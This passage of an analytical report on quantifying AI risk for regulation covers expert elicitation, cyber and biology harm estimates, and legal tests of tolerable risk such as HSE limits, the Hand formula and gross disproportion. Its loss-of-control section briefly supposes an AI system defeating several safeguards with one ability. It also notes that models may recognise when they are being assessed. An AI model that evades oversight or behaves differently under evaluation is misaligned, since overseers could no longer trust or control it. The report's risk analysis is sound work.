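Murray and colleagues built risk models for nine kinds of cyber-attack. For one kind, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, they ran a modified Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then met online to discuss their differences and answered again.

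Each expert had to make about fifty such judgements for this one scenario, so repeating the exercise for the other eight would have taken a great deal of work. Murray and colleagues instead prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI models to estimate the danger from AI models is circular, a problem that could get worse as the models become better at recognising when someone is assessing them.

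The human experts also had trouble. They disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap widened for more capable AI. One expert's figure for risk with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. This gives some support to premise 1, although eight of the nine results depend on an AI model's guesses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

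### A dollar figure for cyber-attacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, go further and compare an estimate with a limit. Their starting point is that leading developers set different capability thresholds, meaning levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. To put these on a common scale, they calculate the expected harm from each type of attack:

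expected harm = attempts a year × probability of success × harm per success.

One study starts with an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides it among ten types of attack. It then estimates how many extra attacks would follow the release of an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and how often those attacks would succeed. The result depends heavily on who can use the system.

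| Who can use the system | Added harm a year | Range, if cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the freedom to copy and modify it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
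| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The reference point is $1 billion a year, taken from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk, although that definition concerns a single incident. To get below that figure, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under ordinary public access.

These estimates are less well supported than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also assumed an effect for each form of access without citing evidence. The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime, because the researchers have not yet run a simulation combining all the uncertainties.

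The paper has two conflicting estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, which suggests a rate of 0.60. Multiplying the success rates for the individual stages gives 0.084, about a seventh as much. The paper uses 0.60 and leaves the discrepancy as an open question. Using 0.084 would reduce the total estimated harm from public access only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because most of that harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes.

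That robustness is a problem for the argument, though. By the paper's calculation, an AI system that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year. The estimate therefore depends little on the advanced hacking ability that worries most people about systems like Mythos Preview.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the figure. The calculation includes harm from extra attacks but not from existing attacks becoming more effective. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes that 5,000 extra attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and that each success causes $4 million in harm, for a total of $12 billion. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 per cent, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation also omits defenders' use of AI. If this cancelled all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would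 remain.

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim from these numbers, that public access to such a system costs more than $1 billion a year. This would be wrong only if AI increased the number of attacks by well under 1 per cent, and they assume 10 to 20 per cent for the common types. The claim is plausible, but $1 billion is only 0.2 per cent of the estimated cost of cybercrime, so many useful technologies that make crime slightly easier would also exceed that threshold.

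Under the proposed threshold, extra safeguards would apply when an AI system completed the whole simulated attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, with a fixed computing budget. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. None of the listed systems from before April 2026 had met it. That month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack twice in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview six times.

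### Why biology has no such figure

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to set a quantitative threshold. Investigators can check a cyber estimate against breach reports and known software flaws. In biology, the number of sophisticated modern attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attempt, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can discuss and refine their estimates of all three, but they have no record to check them against.

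The available tests also cover the wrong stages. AI models already score near the maximum on some questions about planning, while the main obstacles are obtaining materials and doing practical work that requires experience. If someone has a 1 per cent chance of getting through the practical stages, raising the chance of a good plan from 50 to 100 per cent raises the overall chance only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The paper warns against taking too much comfort from this, because laboratory automation is making some practical obstacles easier to overcome.

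A modeller will also underestimate the risk by listing only one route through a stage when attackers have another. If two independent routes work with probabilities a and b, the attackers' chance of getting through is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two routes that each work 20 per cent of the time give them a 36 per cent chance.

Anthropic has run trials to measure how much its models help people write biological protocols. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that these trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. They think a threshold needs a test that current models haven't already mastered, that several groups have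 validated, and that covers the whole path from planning to release. No existing test meets all three conditions.

A laboratory experiment can fill part of the gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that stand in for practical stages of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either just the internet or the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models, and the models' safety filters were switched off. Access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of the tasks.

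A modeller can use this result in place of a guess. If the group with AI had finished twice as often, the modeller would double the probability for the practical stage. Because it didn't do significantly better, the best multiplier for novices using mid-2025 models may be close to one. But the trial leaves considerable uncertainty even about those models. If 5 per cent of people could finish the tasks with the internet alone and AI doubled this to 10 per cent, a trial with about 76 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

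The result is also weak evidence about later AI models. In the simulated corporate attack, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, failed all 15 attempts, and five months later Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten. A regulator still relying on the earlier result that spring would have badly underestimated AI's hacking ability. AI's help with laboratory work may improve more slowly than its hacking, because laboratory work is physical, but finding out would require repeating the trial with newer models. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, whom AI might help in other ways, or estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

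In May 2025, without waiting for this kind of evidence, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The null result doesn't show that this precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic took it after failing to rule the danger out, not after measuring one.

### Loss of control

Risk modellers have even less information when the danger comes from an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Jackson and colleagues note that such cases have no historical parallels and no agreed list of the steps involved, whereas cybersecurity has a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

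Multiplying the probabilities of separate stages is also less reliable for AI risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. But if an AI system is trying to get past them, whatever ability defeats the first may defeat the others too, and the true figure could be close to one in ten.

Anterola and colleagues decided that modelling the harm was not feasible, so they proposed a warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such AI could speed up progress and make new systems harder to understand and control. A developer would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI ability rose about 16 points a year in the earlier period and about 44 points a year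 from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend, so Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

Outsiders could check such a measure, but it gives neither a probability nor an amount of harm, so it can't establish premise 1 by itself. It is also backward-looking, because the research that produced a new model took place before that model was available to help.

### Asking experts for the overall probability

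*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger Delphi study, skips the stages. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The researchers found them through a database of experts, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part.

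The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their area of expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

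They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are, and in the other they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of catastrophe for some of the most serious risks were as follows.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
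| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of at least 10 per cent. The same disaster could count under several categories, so it would be wrong to treat the risks as independent and calculate a chance of at least 85 per cent that one or more catastrophes occurs. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability.

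Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as "calibrated real-world frequencies", and acknowledge several likely biases. The participants study AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Each participant also rated the risks they knew best, which may be the ones that concern them most. Four-fifths of participants were from Europe or North America.

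The wording of the questions could matter as much as who answered them. A participant who added up five years of fraud and cybercrime would reach $100 billion far more easily than one who imagined a single disaster. Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI-assisted cybercrime following one public release would pass that total in under two years. By that estimate, 21 per cent would look very low, but a participant thinking of a million deaths might find it absurdly high.

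Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a probability at 0.1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 20 per cent, the average is about 2.1 per cent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that participants differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The statistical range they give for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for mistakes that all the experts share.

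As a check, they report that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. This is only weakly reassuring, because estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would also meet that standard.

The survey is more useful for comparing risks, or for comparing a world with safeguards to one without. Participants expected pragmatic steps to reduce every risk, often by around half for the most serious ones. But the survey didn't list the steps and each expert imagined a different set, so a legislator can't use the results to judge whether any particular safeguard works.

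### Acting on uncertain probabilities

Premise 2 depends on whether numbers like these are sound enough to support a legal duty. One argument for using them is that regulators can't avoid judging the risk. If they allow a system onto the market without safeguards, they imply that the risk is small enough, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a phrase like "significant risk" doesn't.

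Large losses strengthen this case, since a safeguard can be worth its cost even when the probability is very uncertain. A safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would pay for itself if the yearly chance were above 0.1 per cent. The survey's estimate of 21 per cent over five years is equivalent to about 4.6 per cent a year, so the safeguard would be worthwhile even if the experts had overestimated the risk by a factor of forty.

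Sceptics can answer that this calculation shifts the guesswork to the safeguard's effectiveness, since nobody has measured whether it halves the risk. If the safeguard reduces the risk by only 1 per cent, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 5 per cent to justify the cost, and even the survey's figure would not be high enough.

Critics can also object that this reasoning would support almost any rule. If the loss is $10 trillion, the same safeguard pays for itself at a yearly probability of one in 100,000, and no one can show that the true figure is lower. An opponent of regulation can argue the same way, by suggesting a one-in-100,000 chance that the safeguard will delay an AI system that would have prevented an equally costly pandemic. When both sides can invent a large enough loss, a legislator cannot use the calculation to choose between them.

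Supporters of quantification can reasonably reply that anyone who claims a safeguard would prevent or cause a catastrophe should have to explain how, step by step, and say which steps have been measured. The simulated corporate attack and the laboratory trial each provide some evidence of this kind. A scenario with no measured steps deserves less weight, however large the loss. This rule would filter out many arbitrary claims, but it would also give less weight to loss of control, which may lack measurements because the problem is new rather than because it is unlikely.

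A more basic objection is that nobody can check the result. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a risk model can't be validated without outcomes to compare it with, and that people build such models to avoid those outcomes. They suggest testing parts of the model in experiments and checking whether its conclusions hold when the inputs change. They also suggest building several models with different assumptions, because models that disagree about the total damage may still agree about which safeguard helps most.

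The blackout example shows why that could happen. A safeguard that cut the chance of getting into the network from 0.4 back to 0.2 would prevent 4.5 expected deaths a year. One that cut the chance of causing a blackout from 0.15 to 0.1 would prevent three. If the last stage were a tenth as likely as the modeller thought, they would prevent 0.45 and 0.3. The first safeguard would still prevent more deaths, although it may no longer be worth its cost.

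People may still forget the caveats once a number circulates. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that they use 10 per cent as a convenient level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. But in their discussion they say that under many risk frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be "intolerable" and would probably require action. Vague language has the same problem, however. A developer's threshold of "meaningful" help to an attacker also contains a judgement about probability, and outsiders have less chance of challenging it.

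The uncertainty matters more for some duties than for others. The case for mandatory evaluations is the strongest, because justifying them requires only a credible path to mass harm and an important stage that nobody has measured. Repeating the laboratory trial with new AI models would replace a guess with data, and another null result would be a reason to relax the rules. A duty to add cheap safeguards can also be justified even if the estimate is far off, provided there is evidence that the safeguards work. An error in the estimate does much more harm when it keeps a system off the market. In cybersecurity, the estimates might support restricting access to the most capable systems, but only if better data confirm the assumptions about extra attacks. In biology, a regulator would have to justify the same restriction without a reliable estimate of the harm it would prevent.

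## Tests of how much risk is too much

A regulator who trusts an estimate still has to decide whether the risk is too high. Under Premise 3, either the harm exceeds what is tolerable or the developer can reduce it at proportionate cost. Regulators and courts use four main tests, which can give different results in the same case.

Suppose the harm in the opening example is death, so that an AI system with 100 million users is expected to kill ten of them a year. A safeguard would halve each user's one-in-ten-million annual risk, preventing five deaths a year. Assume for now that these numbers are right and that none of the ten would have died without the system.

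### A fixed limit on risk

The simplest test is a risk threshold, a level of probability and severity above which a regulator will not accept an activity without further safeguards. As a guideline, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets the limit on a person's yearly chance of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a yearly chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

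The AI system passes easily, because its risk is a thousandth of the public limit and a tenth of the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But the test doesn't depend on the number of users, so the system would pass by the same margin if it had a billion users and caused a hundred deaths a year.

HSE accepts that small individual risks can add up to a total that the public won't tolerate. In the second half of the 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, or nearly forty people. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants in danger. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for companies offering adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low.

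An alternative is to limit the expected total number of deaths, N × r, where N is the number of people exposed. Under a limit of one death a year, the AI system would fail with or without the safeguard. But a hundred smaller services with a million users each would all pass, with 0.1 expected deaths each, even though their combined expected total would be the same. A limit on totals therefore needs a rule about what counts as one activity.

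Setting a separate limit for each kind of risk raises the same problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American rocket launches, which once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers. The regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A developer whose system adds a little to many kinds of risk could stay within every separate limit but exceed a combined one.

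An average can also hide the much greater risk that some people face. HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. If all ten deaths occur among a million vulnerable users, the individual risk in that group is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the broadly acceptable level. If they occur among 100,000 users, the risk is 1 in 10,000, which is the limit for the public.

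A test that measures risk within groups must use groups that can be defined beforehand, such as teenagers or people with a history of self-harm. Otherwise a critic could make any product fail the test by defining the group narrowly enough. If ten users died, for example, a group made up of only those ten would have a risk of 100 per cent. A developer may know that a high-risk group exists without knowing which users belong to it.

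### Cost-benefit analysis

Under cost-benefit analysis, a safeguard is worth having if its cost, C, is less than the value of the harm it prevents. For deaths, the condition is

C < deaths prevented × V,

where V is the value of a statistical life. Economists derive V from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current official figure for American transport policy, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. HSE stresses that such a number is not the value of a real person's life, or the compensation due for its loss.

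If preventing one death is worth $14.2 million, preventing five a year is worth $71 million a year. A safeguard that does so passes a cost-benefit test if it costs $50 million a year and fails if it costs $100 million.

Whether the number of users matters here depends on the type of cost. If the safeguard has a fixed cost per user, costs and benefits grow together, and a large developer is in the same position as a small one. If it is software that costs $50 million however many people use it, a developer with 100 million users should install it, but one with 10 million should not, because it would prevent only half a death a year, worth $7.1 million.

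The result can also depend on the choice of V. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* still uses the 2003 figure of £1,336,800, which would make the safeguard worth only about £6.7 million a year. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission once valued children's lives at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million each. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulatory changes, reports that the commission adopted this guidance in April 2024 and withdrew it in February 2026. Under that guidance, the $100 million safeguard would have passed if all five people saved were children, with a benefit of up to $130 million.

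HSE's main criticism of this kind of test is that it places no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous product could stay on sale indefinitely if making it safer cost too much.

### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a similar test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke away from its moorings, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L:

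B < P × L.

If the precaution removes only part of the risk, P should be the reduction in probability. The safeguard reduces each user's risk of death by 1 in 20 million, which would prevent five deaths on average among 100 million users. If a court values each life at $14.2 million, the safeguard is required whenever it costs less than $71 million. Cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer.

A regulator can do the calculation in advance for everyone, whereas a court does it after someone has come to harm, often with a single claimant. A court that looked only at that claimant's risk would multiply 1 in 20 million by $14.2 million and get 71 cents. It could never require a safeguard costing millions, because it would be comparing the cost of protecting everyone with the benefit to one person. The court should compare the total cost of $50 million with the total benefit of $71 million, or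 50 cents with 71 cents per person. It therefore needs a population-level estimate, even when only one person is suing.

### Gross disproportion

British workplace law tilts the comparison towards safety. The leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. HSE's checklist turns this into a formula. A company may omit a safeguard only if

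C / benefit > D,

where D is a disproportion factor. HSE has no fixed method for choosing D, but HSE inspectors in some industries start from rules of thumb: 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks to the public.

In the invented case, each user's risk is low, so a factor of 2 seems appropriate. With that factor, the developer would have to spend up to $142 million a year. The table shows which tests require the safeguard at four prices.

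| Yearly cost | Cost divided by benefit | Cost-benefit analysis or Hand formula | Gross disproportion, factor 2 | Gross disproportion, factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $100 million | 1.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $300 million | 4.2 | No | No | Yes |
| $800 million | 11.3 | No | No | No |

HSE bases the factor on individual risk and on how severe a major accident could be. Ten deaths scattered among 100 million people involve neither a high individual risk nor a major accident. Preventing them therefore adds to the benefit of the safeguard but does not raise the factor.

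HSE combines this test with its fixed limits to form three bands. Above the upper limit, it rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the circumstances are exceptional. In the middle band, people tolerate the risk to get the benefits, provided the company keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the lowest band, HSE doesn't usually ask for further precautions, but the company must still take any that are reasonably practicable.

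If the risk is spread evenly, the AI system is in the lowest band. Its risk is then not above the tolerable limit, so the first half of premise 3 fails. But premise 3 is true if either half is, and the second half still holds if the safeguard costs less than $142 million.

### Which costs count

HSE counts a safeguard's costs to the company but not to the public. This matters more for AI than for factories, because a guard on a machine rarely inconveniences anyone outside the building, while a filter that refuses too many questions makes a chatbot less useful to millions of people. Suppose the $50 million safeguard also makes the chatbot worth 50 cents a year less to each user. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would put the cost at $100 million and reject the safeguard. Under HSE's approach, the cost would be $50 million plus any business the developer lost, and the safeguard would probably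 be compulsory.

If a measure creates new risk from the same hazard, HSE subtracts that risk from the measure's benefit. If the safeguard cut off conversations with people in a crisis, and two of them died each year as a result, it would prevent a net three deaths a year, worth $42.6 million. The $50 million cost would then exceed the benefit, but not by enough to be grossly disproportionate.

A company's ability to pay makes no difference under HSE's approach. Small developers may still get some relief, because a safeguard with a fixed cost provides less benefit when it covers fewer users. With one million users, the safeguard would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, a benefit valued at $710,000, and a cost of $50 million would be seventy times that benefit.

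Uncertainty in the estimate also makes it harder to justify omitting a safeguard. According to HSE's checklist, some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless a company has used the most cautious value, a cost-benefit ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to omit a measure. If the safeguard costs $300 million, its cost is 4.2 times its benefit, so with a factor of 2 the developer seems free to omit it. But if the true number of deaths could be thirty a year, the ratio could be as low as 1.4, which is below the factor.

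Under this rule, a developer would have to spend more when the evidence is worse. Catastrophe estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true toll could be a hundred deaths a year, a cautious regulator could demand up to $1.42 billion for a safeguard whose benefit is probably about $71 million. Premise 2 has to prevent this by excluding estimates that are too weak to support an expensive duty.

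In most workplaces, HSE avoids these calculations by starting from established good practice, which a company can't reject on cost-benefit grounds alone. AI developers have had much less time to establish good practice, so regulators would have to rely on explicit calculations more often.

### Many deaths at once

A one per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 users has the same expected toll as the ten scattered deaths and poses the same risk to each person. A cost-benefit analysis that treated all deaths alike would value both harms at $142 million a year.

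Many regulators are stricter about single accidents that could kill many people. Under HSE's guideline for major industrial sites, an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A one per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is fifty times that frequency. The guideline derives from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

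Regulators often express such limits on an FN-curve, a graph showing the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. To extend HSE's guideline to 1,000 deaths, a regulator has to choose how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year if the frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, and 1 in 2 million if it falls with the square of that number. Existing limits vary even more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

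HSE justifies the extra weight by pointing out that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A large accident also damages public trust in the people who are supposed to prevent it. Other reasons to be stricter about large accidents are that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community, whereas a developer can learn from scattered deaths and fix the cause before more people die.

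The objection to giving large accidents extra weight is that each victim loses just as much in a small accident, so the weighting can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator counts each death in a large accident as three and can afford only one of two safeguards. One would prevent five scattered deaths a year. The other would make a disaster less likely, preventing an average of two deaths a year, which the regulator counts as six. The regulator chooses the second, and on average three more people die each year than if it had chosen the first.

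It would be better to estimate the additional damage from a disaster separately, and give large accidents only as much extra weight as that damage warrants. Aversion to large accidents is a weak reason by itself to let more people die. But the extra weight could be very large for the worst AI scenarios, since a catastrophe that killed much of the population could also destroy the institutions needed for recovery.

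### Benefits to some users, harms to others

If a regulator is deciding whether an AI system should be available at all, the benefits to users matter too. If each of the 100 million users gets $5 of benefit a year, the total is $500 million, far more than the $142 million assigned to the ten deaths.

Some people reject this comparison because the people who gain are not the people who die. A small convenience for each of 100 million users does not compensate the ten who die, and nobody experiences the combined benefit. On this view, adding up everyone's gains and losses treats separate people as if they were one.

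A reasonable reply is that, if the risk is spread evenly, every user gets a good deal. Each gains $5 and bears a risk valued at $1.42, using the official value of a life. People accept similar trade-offs when they drive or use electricity. HSE notes that electricity kills a number of people every year and saves many more.

This reply fails if the risk is concentrated. If all ten deaths occur among a million vulnerable users, each of them bears a risk valued at $142 a year in return for a $5 benefit. The total net benefit is still $358 million, but those million users would be better off without the system. The reply also fails for people who never use the system, such as victims of an AI-assisted cyber-attack.

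A limit on individual risk is supposed to protect such people. HSE describes it as "equity-based" because it gives everyone the same protection, whatever the benefits to others. But the million vulnerable users have a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the public limit, so the limit would not help them. A regulator could instead require the benefits to exceed the risks for each recognisable group. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out many useful things, including most roads, which endanger some people who rarely use them. It makes more sense as a reason to add safeguards for the group that loses, or to restrict that group's access, than as a reason to withdraw the system from everyone.

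The objection is weaker against requiring safeguards than against approving products. When a safeguard costs only the developer's money, nobody has to weigh one user's convenience against another's life. But that tradeoff does arise when the safeguard makes the system less useful.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues made an early case for risk thresholds in AI. For example, a company might set a limit in advance, in percentage points, on how much its system may increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. It would then use a risk model to work out what level of AI capability would exceed this limit. That level would become a capability threshold, used in place of the risk threshold because it is easier to measure.

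Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit of harm would help companies divide their safety spending sensibly between risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Setting a limit on risk beforehand would also make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. However, companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. Having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack would make it harder for any one of them to steer the result. Because AI risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

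Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are more willing to act on imperfect numbers. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, set where AI begins to add substantially to a risk rather than where the harm becomes severe. They say some thresholds should ignore safety filters, since users can often get around them. They also argue that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators should weigh the benefits when the risk is lower.

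One option from Raman and colleagues is to compare a threshold with the upper end of the range of plausible results, not the average. This would have mattered in Anthropic's biology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, where the ratio of 1.97 fell just short of the warning level of 2. Almost any margin of error would have extended past 2, so Anthropic would have needed a larger trial. They add that a small but detectable increase in risk should not count as intolerable, because such a rule would discourage developers from measuring carefully.

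Neither proposal sets a numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues use the letters X and Y in their example, and Raman and colleagues leave similar blanks in theirs. This is understandable, because choosing the numbers means putting a value on human life and deciding how cautious to be. But until someone chooses them, regulators can't use either threshold to decide whether ten deaths a year are too many.

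Developers' own policies are no more definite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider could not use those policies to judge the invented case.

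The debate remained unsettled in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still mostly used capability thresholds, which often leave out how likely the harm is and how well society could defend itself. They also found no agreed way to combine different risks into one decision. Some industries allow a company to offset a new risk by reducing another, but it is unclear how a developer could offset a risk of discrimination by reducing the risk of cyber-attacks, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole system. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to AI because the uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to measure. That is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but a legislator who required safeguards without considering their cost would still be making a less open trade-off.

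### Who should set the level

If no one else sets a limit on risk, the developer in effect sets one whenever it releases a system. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice. Raman and colleagues agree that the industry should not decide alone, and cite a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

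Developers' knowledge of their own systems helps them estimate the risk, but it doesn't help them decide how much of it other people should bear. Technical expertise can't determine whether D should be 2 or 10, and a developer that pays for the safeguard has an interest in the lower figure. It would be sensible for legislators or an accountable regulator to choose the limits and the value of a life, for developers to produce the estimates, and for independent assessors to check them.

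Choosing a legitimate regulator is harder when users live in many countries. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one. Governments may also value lives differently. At $14.2 million per life, the $50 million safeguard passes a cost-benefit test, but at $1.42 million it fails by a wide margin. A developer that sold the same version everywhere would have to meet the strictest standard among its main markets. Users elsewhere would get the extra protection, and any resulting loss of usefulness, without having had a say.

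## Duties to people who cannot be named in advance

A cost-benefit test can show that a safeguard is worth its cost. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the developer owes protection to the people exposed, even though nobody can say which of them will be harmed. In the running example, an AI system with 100 million users causes about ten deaths a year, and a safeguard would prevent five of them. Suppose the safeguard costs the developer nothing but makes the system slightly more annoying to use, and each user would pay 50 cents a year to avoid this.

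Exposing a user to a one-in-ten-million risk seems too minor to wrong them. If so, a critic can fairly ask how a developer wrongs 100 million users by exposing each of them to that risk.

### Whether a tiny risk wrongs anyone

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk by others, nobody could drive a car or light a stove in a block of flats. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, keeps the right but allows people to exchange risks. Drivers put up with the danger from other people's cars, and in return they may drive too. He proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

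Under this rule, an ordinary user whose benefits outweigh their risk has little to complain about, but a non-user who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud may have a strong complaint. The rule also gives users a reason to accept the safeguard, since others put up with similar nuisances for their sake, though it doesn't settle how much nuisance is fair.

Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection to a principle is weighed individually, not added to other people's. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose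 anything comparable.

The five users whom the safeguard would save stand to lose as much as the technician does. But when the developer decides, each is one of 100 million people with a very small risk. Contractualists disagree about which of these facts determines the strength of a person's complaint.

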